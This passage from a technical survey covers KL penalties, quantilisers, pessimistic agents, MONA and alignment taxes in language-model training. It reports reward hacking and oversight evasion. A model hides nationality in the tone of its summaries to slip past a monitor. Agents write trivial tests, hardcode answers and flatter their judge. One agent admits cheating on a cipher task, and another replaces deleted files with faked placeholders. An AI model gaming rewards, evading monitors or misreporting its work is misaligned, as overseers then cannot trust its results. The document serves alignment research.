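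### Bonuses for exploring

New comparisons can cover only answers that the model produces, and a model close to its reference may take a very long time to produce B. An exploration bonus raises the scores of rarely tried answers, where pessimism would lower them, so that the model will give those answers and people will judge them.

Earlier methods built the bonus into the training of the reward model. They minimised

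(error in predicting people's choices) − κ·max_π(E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref))

where κ sets the size of the bonus. The aim was to favour reward models under which some policy could do very well, in the hope that these would give high scores to untested answers.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus does not affect the final policy. The maximum equals β·log Z, where Z is the normalising constant in the formula for π*, and the reward equals β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Because β·log Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, predicted choices depend only on the term containing π*. The bonus depends only on β·log Z, so training can increase it by adding a constant to every score without changing the policy.

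With other divergences, the same kind of bonus is harmful. Under forward KL, it equals −KL(π_ref‖π) up to constants, so it pulls the model back towards the reference. Li and colleagues prove similar results for a broad family of penalties that includes the chi-squared divergence.

The result for ordinary KL depends on training being free to shift all the scores. If the reward model had to give the reference's replies an average score of zero, β·log Z would equal β·KL(π_ref‖π*), and the bonus would favour moving away from the reference, as intended. So the proof rules out only one common formulation of the bonus.

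Li and colleagues' own bonus depends directly on the reference's probabilities and is largest for replies that the reference rarely produces. They report that it generally beat iterated preference training without a bonus, and that its best version beat several earlier bonuses. They also report that it led models to sample more of the replies that were unlikely under their references.

Such a bonus would favour both B and C, which is acceptable while collecting judgements but not in a model people rely on. Developers could use an exploring model only to gather comparisons, then use what they learned to train a more cautious model for release.

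### References that follow gradually

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, let the reference follow the model gradually instead of replacing it all at once. Their reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights. Each update sets it to η times its old weights plus 1 − η times the model's current weights. They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. At these settings, the reference takes about 690 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the model.

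An averaged reference limits the model's speed, not how far it goes. Zhang and Ba analyse what happens when the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction. The gap between model and reference settles at a constant size. With a fixed reference, the model then stops. With an averaged one that updates at every step, their equations imply that both keep moving, at

(1 − η)/(1 − η + s)

times the speed of training without a penalty, where s grows with β and with the learning rate. If η is 0.99 and s is 0.01, the model moves at half speed. A steady push towards an exploit would therefore still get it there, only later.

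In their main experiment, Zhang and Ba trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. Across seven question sets, GRPO averaged 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with the averaged reference. A better estimator of the KL divergence, which computes it exactly for the most likely tokens, then raised the average to about 42%. Most of their headline relative gain of 35.6% therefore comes from the estimator.

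In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems. It also improved when it had 16 attempts at each question, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce coverage at that number of attempts. Even with a moving reference, Zhang and Ba still needed a small penalty to keep training from collapsing.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also updates the reference during training and reports AIME accuracy up to 6 points higher than DAPO's. The method also corrects the KL objective and changes how training reuses old samples, so it is unclear how much the moving reference contributed.

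### Limiting support instead of distance

Another way to loosen the constraint is to keep the reference fixed but require the model to match less of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that a KL penalty makes a model copy all the reference's probabilities, including its uncertainty between right and wrong steps. Their method, APO, uses the reference only to identify the eight most likely tokens at each point. Training can concentrate probability on a correct answer without penalty. When an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens and raises the total probability of the other tokens in the reference's top eight.

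They chose eight after feeding Qwen2.5-Math-7B the correct solutions to 1,000 problems, one token at a time. The solution's next token was the model's first choice 83.8% of the time and among its top eight 97.5% of the time. But if misses were independent, only about 8% of 100-token solutions would stay within the top eight at every token, although the model might find another correct solution that does.

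Wang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The table gives averages over five tests, with 256 attempts per question on the three competition sets and 16 on the other two:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | Many attempts | Llama-3.2-3B, one attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7% | 77.0% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 48.7% | 76.6% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
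| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.5% | 75.1% | 22.0% | 47.0% |
| APO | 50.7% | 78.1% | 25.5% | 47.1% |

APO did best of the three training methods in every column, and did so again on a general-purpose Qwen model. Its gains were small when the models had many attempts at each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved one more question with APO than with plain GRPO on each of two competition sets, and a handful more on the larger tests. On Llama, APO recovered only about 3 of the 11 points of coverage that GRPO had lost, hardly more than the KL penalty did.

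One difference between APO and an ordinary KL penalty is that APO acts only on wrong answers, so Wang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty limited to wrong answers. It scored 46.8% with one attempt on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, better than the usual penalty but still below GRPO with no penalty. This suggests that it also matters that APO preserves a set of tokens instead of matching proportions. Removing the pull towards the top eight tokens lowered APO's score from 50.7% to 48.9%.

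The pull on each token is proportional to the probability the model still gives it, so a token whose probability has fallen almost to zero is barely pulled back up. This may be why so much of Llama's lost coverage did not return.

A limit on tokens would also do little to stop an exploit. An answer with a probability of one in a million might contain just six tokens that the reference gives a 10% chance each, with every other token almost certain. All six could easily be among the reference's top eight choices. The checks in these experiments would have rejected the answer, but if a learned reward scored it highly, training could concentrate on it without any penalty.

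## Would a strictly conservative agent be useful enough?

Some researchers have asked whether much stricter conservatism could make far more capable agents safe. Such an agent could do only what people already do, or at least only things whose purpose they can understand. A strict enough rule would probably prevent most disasters, but it might also prevent the agent from doing anything that people can't do themselves.

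### Power and danger rise together

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on an AI safety forum, makes this objection to quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution. The essay suggests getting that distribution by asking a language model trained on human writing how a good person would attempt the task. If q is 1, the system draws one answer and acts on it, so it does about as well as a random good person. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either.

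A developer could ask for an extremely capable person instead. That might bring the system up to the best human performance, but capable people can also do more damage. In the essay's example, a biologist's very useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Lowering q goes further, because the system draws many answers and keeps the best. That answer might come from a better biologist than any now alive, or from the model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist. Each gain in power takes the system further from the ordinary behaviour that made the distribution trustworthy.

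The danger that comes with this power depends on how often human attempts succeed and how often they cause disaster. Suppose that one in a million human attempts at a problem solves it and one in a billion causes a disaster. If the score ranks solutions above ordinary attempts, a quantiliser with q at one in a million will solve the problem nearly every time, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If disasters were as common as solutions, the upper bound on that chance would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. The objection is therefore strongest for problems that people almost never solve, where nobody can measure either rate well.

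Strong selection also takes a lot of compute. Finding a one-in-a-million answer by simple sampling takes about a million samples, and according to the essay, this probably could not compete with training a bigger model.

A commenter replies that the essay makes the wrong comparison. On tasks that need only mild selection, quantilisers are meant to be safer than a system that searches for the highest-scoring action regardless of what people do, not safer than the language model they sample from. This fits the title of Jessica Taylor's original paper, which offers quantilisers for "limited optimization". The abstract that MIRI published gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser choosing from the top 10% of human trading strategies would cause at most ten times the expected harm of an ordinary trader,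 while a maximiser has no such limit.

The reply defends quantilisers well for tasks like trading, but it doesn't answer the objection for quantum chemistry. Its author worries more that the trusted distribution may itself be unsafe, which is the problem with imitated references. Another comment points out that the guarantee depends on a limit on how much hidden harm an action can do. Even without that limit, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary human behaviour. But if a very rare action can do unlimited damage, the expected harm from ordinary human behaviour may already be enormous, so the bound gives little protection.

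### Many slightly better steps

An agent might get around the limit on power by being only slightly better than people at each step of a long task. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each step adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the plan's value, and the scores are accurate. The table compares selecting whole plans with selecting each step separately, with results in standard deviations of the value of human plans.

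| What the agent chooses from | Average result above a typical human plan | Most that any plan's probability can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of whole plans | 2.7 | 100 times |
| Best 1% of actions at each step | 26.7 | 10²⁰⁰ times |
| Best half of actions at each step | 8.0 | 10³⁰ times |
| All but the worst 4.5% of actions at each step | 1.0 | 100 times |

A person would match the third row by luck less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, even though people often take each action in it. The steps of a real task depend on one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, 100 actions at the 99th percentile can add up to a plan far beyond the 99th percentile, so mild selection at each step could produce something new.

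The limits for the separate steps multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer. So to keep the guarantee that goes with the best 1% of whole plans, the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step. It would then gain less than half as much as from selecting whole plans (last column).

The weaker bound reflects a real danger. Suppose an agent crashes a market only if it makes a particular choice at all 100 steps, and people make that choice half the time. People would cause the crash about once in 10³⁰ attempts. An agent that chooses from the better-scoring half at each step could cause it every time if the score favoured that choice. An observer who checked each step would see only ordinary trading.

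Another comment on the essay suggests that a developer could keep asking the model for fairly good biology research while training it on its own outputs, so that its standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. This loses the original limit for the same reason that repeatedly resetting the reference does. The essay's author preferred it to asking directly for superhuman work, but thought that a gradual path could well lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

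### Planning for the worst plausible world

A different approach is to make the agent cautious about what it doesn't understand and let it ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent considers many models of how the world works and updates its belief in each with evidence. To plan, it keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a fixed share s of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

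To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. The agent also defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

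Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. Neither result shows how long this takes.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened but that the agent's models can detect. For any such event, the agent has a variant of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models fit all past evidence equally well. As long as the variant is among the models that the agent plans for, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor. In the analysis of KL budgets by Cohen and colleagues, similar variants of the imitator's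 hypotheses let the agent misbehave while using little of its KL budget, whereas here they make the agent more cautious.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − s)/(c·w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model and c is the variant's weight relative to that model. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. Nor does the mentor need to recognise the danger, since it is enough that the mentor wouldn't cause the event.

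The required pessimism can be extreme, however. Suppose that the variant has a millionth of the true model's weight and that the agent starts with 1% belief in the true model. To keep the risk below 1%, s must be at least 99.99999999%. If s is 95%, the formula guarantees nothing. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a long period would help by raising the agent's belief in the true model, but even if that belief reached almost 100%, s would still have to be about 99.999999%.

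### Can the agent do better than its mentor?

A strictly conservative agent can outperform its mentor in at least one simple case. Suppose a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, their agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But it improves on the mentor only by choosing an action the mentor already takes more often.

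Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent should do better than a human mentor on realistic tasks. People often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and an agent with its pessimism level, s, at 99% should be able to exploit them. This is plausible, but the safety formula may require far more pessimism than 99%, and far fewer patterns are certain enough to meet that higher threshold. Cohen and Hutter expect, but have not proved, that performance declines smoothly as pessimism rises, which would leave highly pessimistic agents modestly better than people. They had also shown that a stronger performance guarantee, under which the agent eventually acts optimally, is incompatible with safety.

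Doing better in an unprecedented way is harder, because the safety result applies equally to good and bad events. If nobody has ever cured a disease, the first cure would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to the mentor. Once the mentor has cured someone, the result no longer prevents the agent from curing others. Such an agent could be very useful for spreading and improving on what people can already do, but a poor choice for discovering the cure.

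A fixed level of pessimism doesn't block all novelty, though. Every moment is new in some detail, and if an event takes a long description, the variant corresponding to it may have too little weight for the agent to consider. So the agent might still make a discovery that is complicated to describe, or cause a disaster that is equally complicated to describe.

Nobody can build this agent for a realistic environment, because its calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of world models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its properties.

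### Rewarding steps that an overseer can foresee

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind object that KL divergence has no direct connection to how dangerous or surprising a policy is, or to how hard it is to supervise. They also note that a quantiliser's q and base distribution are hard to choose. They have tried a method that works with existing language models, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which restricts an agent to plans that an overseer can understand.

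Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. An agent can therefore learn to prepare a trick early and profit from it later, even if nobody notices the connection. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because each step looks useful to the overseer.

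In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications. It summarised each application, then used only that summary to decide whether to accept the application. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They didn't want the model to use nationality, so a second model penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Without nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

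With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described her debts as very low relative to her income. The summary for an otherwise identical English teacher warned that she had very little left to spend. The model's score fell sharply when the team changed the applicants' nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. Each method gave similar results in all five training runs.

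MONA thus lost nearly 30 percentage points of measured accuracy, none of which the team wanted. But the loss would have been just as large if the hidden information had been a legitimate clue that the overseer hadn't thought of. The model would have had no incentive to put the clue in its summary, because the summary received no reward from the later decision.

The result also depended on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When the team based approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the summaries, the trained model learned to influence the fixed one through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

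### How much the overseer has to notice

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and write a program that passed it. With MONA, it wrote better tests, and its programs did better on separate tests that the team had kept back.

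Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why this worked. The team had told the rater to judge only whether the tests were correct, and a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the rater, itself a language model, probably also rated thorough tests slightly higher, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare for a later cheat, but the overseer still has to rate the honest step slightly higher, or the model has to tend to take it from the start.

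It also does nothing about a cheat that takes only one step. In the second stage, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The team discouraged this with a separate penalty on long programs. They argue that single-step cheats are easier to spot, so a developer should keep each step small enough to evaluate.

### The performance that MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. A MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would not have approved of it. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that giving up good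 plans that people can't understand is probably worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended monitoring instead.

But Go has a verifiable reward, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. MONA makes more sense where an agent might get a high score by fooling its evaluator.

A MONA agent can still surpass the people who guide it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. At every step, it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over from there. Small improvements can therefore accumulate, as in the 100-step plans, but each must lead to a position from which the expert could carry on. The agent can miss moves like Move 37, because an expert who can't see how to use a position will put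 a low value on reaching it.

Less restrictive overseers could approve actions that seem useful for the agent's own plan, even if they couldn't finish the job themselves, or they could rely on a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more approval depends on actual outcomes, the more reward the agent will earn and the less safe it will be. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing an overseer therefore involves the same trade-off between power and safety as setting the quantiliser's q.

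Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced a perfect overseer with a learned one. In this small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two boxes for double reward. Heath trained one classifier to recognise intended behaviour and another to recognise cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval:

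| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released. The third comes from Heath's own run, which lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent may not have had time to learn the task, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. A longer run could have made the agent more useful, or taught it to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

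## Does the cost push developers to weaken conservatism?

Researchers usually call the cost of making an AI system safer an alignment tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. An aligned system is roughly one that does what people want. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, describes two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it.

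Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, divides alignment taxes into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax, or capability tax, makes the model worse at something. A development tax takes up researchers' time, money or computing power, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the release. A proximity penalty can involve all three. It may lower the model's final scores and slow training, and it requires the developer to run the reference model, as well as the model in training, on every sampled answer.

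Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing would make up for it when people use the model. If a safer model needs two attempts at every task to match a less safe one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at 10% of tasks and one attempt at the rest, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which overlooks that those tasks would have taken one attempt anyway.)

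In mathematics training, a proximity penalty often lowers measured scores only slightly. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained by GRPO averaged 53.4% across five sets of problems with a KL penalty and 54.0% without one. Most of the difference came from a single set, and the penalised model did slightly better on AIME questions. In the Anchored Policy Optimization experiments, the penalty lowered a larger Qwen model's score on single attempts by about four points. For the agents that operate phone apps, however, a very small penalty raised scores.

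### When a developer gains by dropping a safeguard

Even a small tax can matter in a competitive market. Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those rivals were used more widely, although he notes that they differed in other ways too.

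Developers can have an incentive to drop safeguards that benefit society, because they bear the cost while other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a penalty costs its developer 2 units, saves the developer 1 by preventing embarrassing failures, and saves everyone else 3. Society gains 2 units if the developer keeps the penalty, but the developer gains 1 by dropping it. In general, if c is the cost, s the developer's own saving and e the saving to others, the developer keeps the penalty only when s > c, while society benefits whenever s + e > c.

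Competition can stop developers from keeping a penalty that would benefit all of them. Suppose that only 0.5 of the 2 units is a direct loss, and that the other 1.5 is business that goes to a rival without a penalty. With two such developers, each one's gain or loss, compared with neither using a penalty, is as follows:

| | Rival keeps the penalty | Rival drops the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | +0.5 | −1 |
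| Developer drops it | +1.5 | 0 |

Each developer does better by dropping the penalty, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept it than if both dropped it. A rule requiring both to keep it would solve the problem. Leike likewise expects that companies in highly competitive markets won't be able to sustain large alignment taxes unless somebody enforces common standards.

A single developer would keep the penalty if the law made it pay for more than a third of the harm to others, because its saving would then rise above 2 units. It would also keep the penalty if customers paid more than 1 unit extra for a more reliable model, or if engineers cut the cost of the penalty to below 1 unit.

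However, reputation and customer demand discourage only the failures that people notice. Customers will leave a model that has learned to write gibberish for a high score, but they may stay with one that has learned to flatter them or to sound sure of a wrong answer. The developer itself is therefore likely to benefit least from conservatism when the errors it prevents would fool users as well as the reward model.

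Safety training can also have a negative tax. Leike's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. The training that made the model better behaved also made it much easier to use, so OpenAI didn't have to sacrifice sales for safety. This is evidence about RLHF as a whole, though, and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty within it.

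A developer may also find a cheaper way to get the benefits it cares about. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 as a way to stop a model from forgetting old skills. Larger penalties helped somewhat, but averaging the weights of the models from before and after training gave a much better trade-off. A developer who kept the penalty only to prevent forgetting would then have little reason to keep it. If the penalty had also been limiting the exploitation of a flawed reward, other people might lose that protection without anyone having decided to remove it. (Averaging also keeps a model closer to where it started, so some of the protection would probably remain.)

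The pressure is weaker when a company uses a model only for its own safety research. Leike supposes that the computing for such research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% would then raise that figure to only 11%. Delay would matter more than performance here, because the research has to keep up with the models it is meant to make safe.

### Recipes without a penalty

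Developers have loosened proximity penalties since 2019. Lambert reports that in their early work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted β to reach it. If the divergence was at least 20% above the target, β rose by 2% at each update, which would multiply it by about seven over 100 updates. Developers later settled on a small, fixed β. Many who trained reasoning models with verifiable rewards then dropped the penalty to help the models learn, as DAPO's developers did in 2025.

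The developers of GLM-5, a large open model released in early 2026, also removed the KL term from reasoning training, which covered mathematics, science, programming and tool use. Their technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), says they did this "to accelerate RL improvement". The stated reason is speed rather than a better final result. If a penalty as weak as those in most reasoning recipes only slows training, a developer could in principle keep it and pay for more computing. But new models appear every few weeks, so developers may find a delay as unwelcome as a lower score.

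Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a larger example. Kimi (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no KL penalty or reference policy. But Huang and colleagues count K2 among the models trained with reference resets, so it did have a reference, though not one that held it near its original starting point.

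The clearest account of the trade-off comes from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They generated 14,600 tasks, each with an automatic test, and used them to train Qwen 3.5 models. The one with 9 billion parameters improved on all of these benchmarks:

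| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal tasks) | 16.1% | 28.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Lite (easier terminal tasks) | 41.9% | 57.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, with a terminal | 73.3% | 91.1% |

Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The instability worsened once an agent had taken more than 10 turns, and terminal tasks often take more than 20. Early experiments with fewer than five turns did not have this problem. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but reward was lower overall than in runs without one, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

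Ivison and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty reduced the reward. They also protected against late collapse by testing the model every 100 steps on Terminal-Bench Lite and keeping the best version, a form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found with their learned rewards that early stopping can have much the same effect as a penalty. However, early stopping needs a test that the developer trusts more than the training reward.

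### A recipe that needed one

A penalty can also improve performance by letting a developer use a faster but less stable training method. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Such a model seldom reasons step by step at first, so they chose an algorithm that strongly amplifies improbable tokens. When they compared four algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter model, the three that raised the reward fastest were also the three most prone to collapse, in the same order.

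They stabilised the fastest one partly with a KL penalty. When they trained the smaller model without the penalty as a test, the variety of the outputs collapsed, and eventually the reward did too. With the penalty, the reward rose steadily. The penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), and they replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps.

In the next stage of training, Tang and colleagues removed the penalty because they expected it to restrict exploration unnecessarily. By then they had fine-tuned the base model on short, correct solutions from the first stage, which gave training a more stable start. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME questions was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the stage without the penalty. They had also changed the way long answers count in training, so it is unclear how much of the last gain came from dropping the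 penalty. But the team had kept the penalty while it helped, so removing it later looks more like ordinary engineering than a retreat from safety under commercial pressure.

### Limits on drift from the sampler

In several of these recipes, a different limit now does part of what the penalty did. Large training systems use one program to generate answers and another to update the model. The two programs can give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because they round numbers differently. When answers take a long time to generate, the model may also have changed before training uses them. In both cases, training can go wrong because it treats the answers as if the current model had just produced them.

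The *GLM-5* team handle the rounding problem by dropping a token from the update if one program gives it more than twice the probability that the other does. For Tmax, Ivison and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.1 to the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.003, the GLM-5 rule drops the token, but the difference of 0.002 is far below the Tmax threshold. A token with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65 passes the GLM-5 rule but exceeds the Tmax threshold.

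There is good evidence that limits of this general kind prevent collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch had no earlier reference to stay near, so GRPO penalised departures from the model that had produced the current batch of answers. When the reward came only at the end of each attempt, errors rose during training without this penalty. The Tmax team also found that its rule limited collapse. But in Ring-Zero's tests, a rule like GLM-5's delayed collapse without preventing it. Training collapsed within about 800 steps without the rule and after about 2,700 with it, and stayed stable only with a further correction to the mismatch.

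Like a moving reference, these limits restrict how fast the model changes but not how far, so they don't replace the protection that a fixed reference gives against a flawed reward. For example, if a rule lets a token become at most 28% more likely with each batch, a token with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain after 56 batches without breaking the rule.

Developers notice a collapse at once because it ruins a training run they have paid for. They may not notice that the model has learned to exploit its reward, since the reward goes up. So it isn't surprising that they have put so much work into stability. Their success there is only weak evidence that they have also dealt with exploitation.

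### Competition or better rewards?

Lambert attributes the decline of the penalty to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. On this view, developers gave up a safeguard they no longer needed. A more worrying explanation is that they gave it up because it slowed them down, and would do the same where it was still needed.

Developers' stated reasons concern speed, reward and exploration, which fits the worrying explanation. However, the Tmax researchers made the same choice as Moonshot AI and the GLM-5 team, and Tmax comes from a non-profit institute and a university, which have no market share to protect, although academics do compete for benchmark scores. Lambert is one of the Tmax researchers, so his lecture and the Tmax paper aren't independent views of the field.

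The two explanations can both be true. In the earlier example, a penalty that cost 2 units saved the developer 1 and everyone else 3. If a sound automatic check reduced those savings to 0.5 each, the penalty would cost more than it saved, and dropping it would be best for both the developer and society. A developer who looks only at its own costs will drop the penalty in both cases, so its decision doesn't show whether dropping it was best for society, which depends on how reliable the reward is.

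The Tmax tasks show that an automatic test can be far less reliable than it looks. For a later version of the paper, Ivison and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol inspect the original tasks. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to confirm that an agent had finished the job, and another 10.9% as having the answer or the tests in the files the agent started with. It found problems in all but 7.7%. The model may have been too strict, but the team trusted its verdicts enough to repair more than 12,000 tasks and discard about 1,000.

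The runs with the KL penalty earned less reward, but if most of the tests were weak, some of the extra reward in the other runs may have come from passing tests without doing the work. Some must also have come from real improvement, because the unpenalised model did better on separate benchmarks, including bug fixes and mathematics. Scores for a penalised model on those benchmarks would show whether the penalty had reduced its real ability.

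A light check of the trained model's work on Terminal-Bench found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its outputs, but it read the key from the program's memory instead. It called this cheating in its written reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the financial documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The check didn't include a penalised model for comparison, and two cases are too few to show that the missing penalty caused the cheating.

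Even when problems have known correct answers, developers often use a fallible judge to grade the model's responses. Ring-Zero began by checking for exact matches, but on harder problems the same answer can take many forms, so Tang and colleagues switched to a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. The GLM-5 team also used judge models for some of the reasoning tasks on which they dropped the penalty. A judge that can see the correct answer is much harder to fool than one that decides whether a reply is helpful, but it can still make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit.

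### Where the reward is learned

The most important test is whether developers keep a penalty when they train on learned rewards, but there is little public evidence on this. GLM-5 had a separate training stage for general conversation, which rewarded correctness, empathy and good writing. The *GLM-5* report warns that one type of reward model used in this stage is especially prone to exploitation. As protection, the team combined that type with fixed rules and with language models that write out their evaluations, which are harder to exploit but less consistent. The team also used replies by human experts as examples of style, because models trained only on their own outputs tend to become wordy and formulaic. The description of this stage does not mention a KL penalty, but the team may still have used one.

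They then added a final stage that works much like a proximity penalty. The model generated answers, and training rewarded each token by

log(π_teacher / π)

where π is the model in training and π_teacher is an earlier version of it, saved at the end of a previous stage. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. So after several stages of training, the team pulled the model back towards its earlier versions. The purpose was to recover skills that later training had damaged. It would not remove an exploit that the teacher had already learned, because the model would copy that as well.

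Some teams protect a learned reward by making it harder to exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, with a language model judging the predictions. The models learned to raise their scores by praising their own work. The team then hid the models' reasoning from the judge and based part of the reward on a fixed check that the judge's biases could not affect. These changes target the error directly, whereas a KL penalty would have penalised every unusual prediction. However, they address only exploits that someone has already found.

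Others do keep a KL term when the reward is weak. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics without using correct answers. The two rewards were the model's agreement with its other attempts and its confidence in its own answers. A model can maximise either by giving the same confident answer to everything, and training on only one reward collapsed. Using both delayed the collapse in the smaller model but didn't reliably prevent it. Both sizes of model stayed stable only with an added KL penalty aimed at the tokens with the most extreme influence on training. The smaller one peaked at 73.0% on school mathematics problems and still scored at least 64.9% when the experiment ended at step 340.

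*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for designing catalysts, also keeps a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned starting model. The stated aims are to stop the model's language from deteriorating and to prevent "exploitative outputs". DPO and similar methods build the reference model into the objective, so developers who use them can lower β but can't remove the reference model without changing the method.

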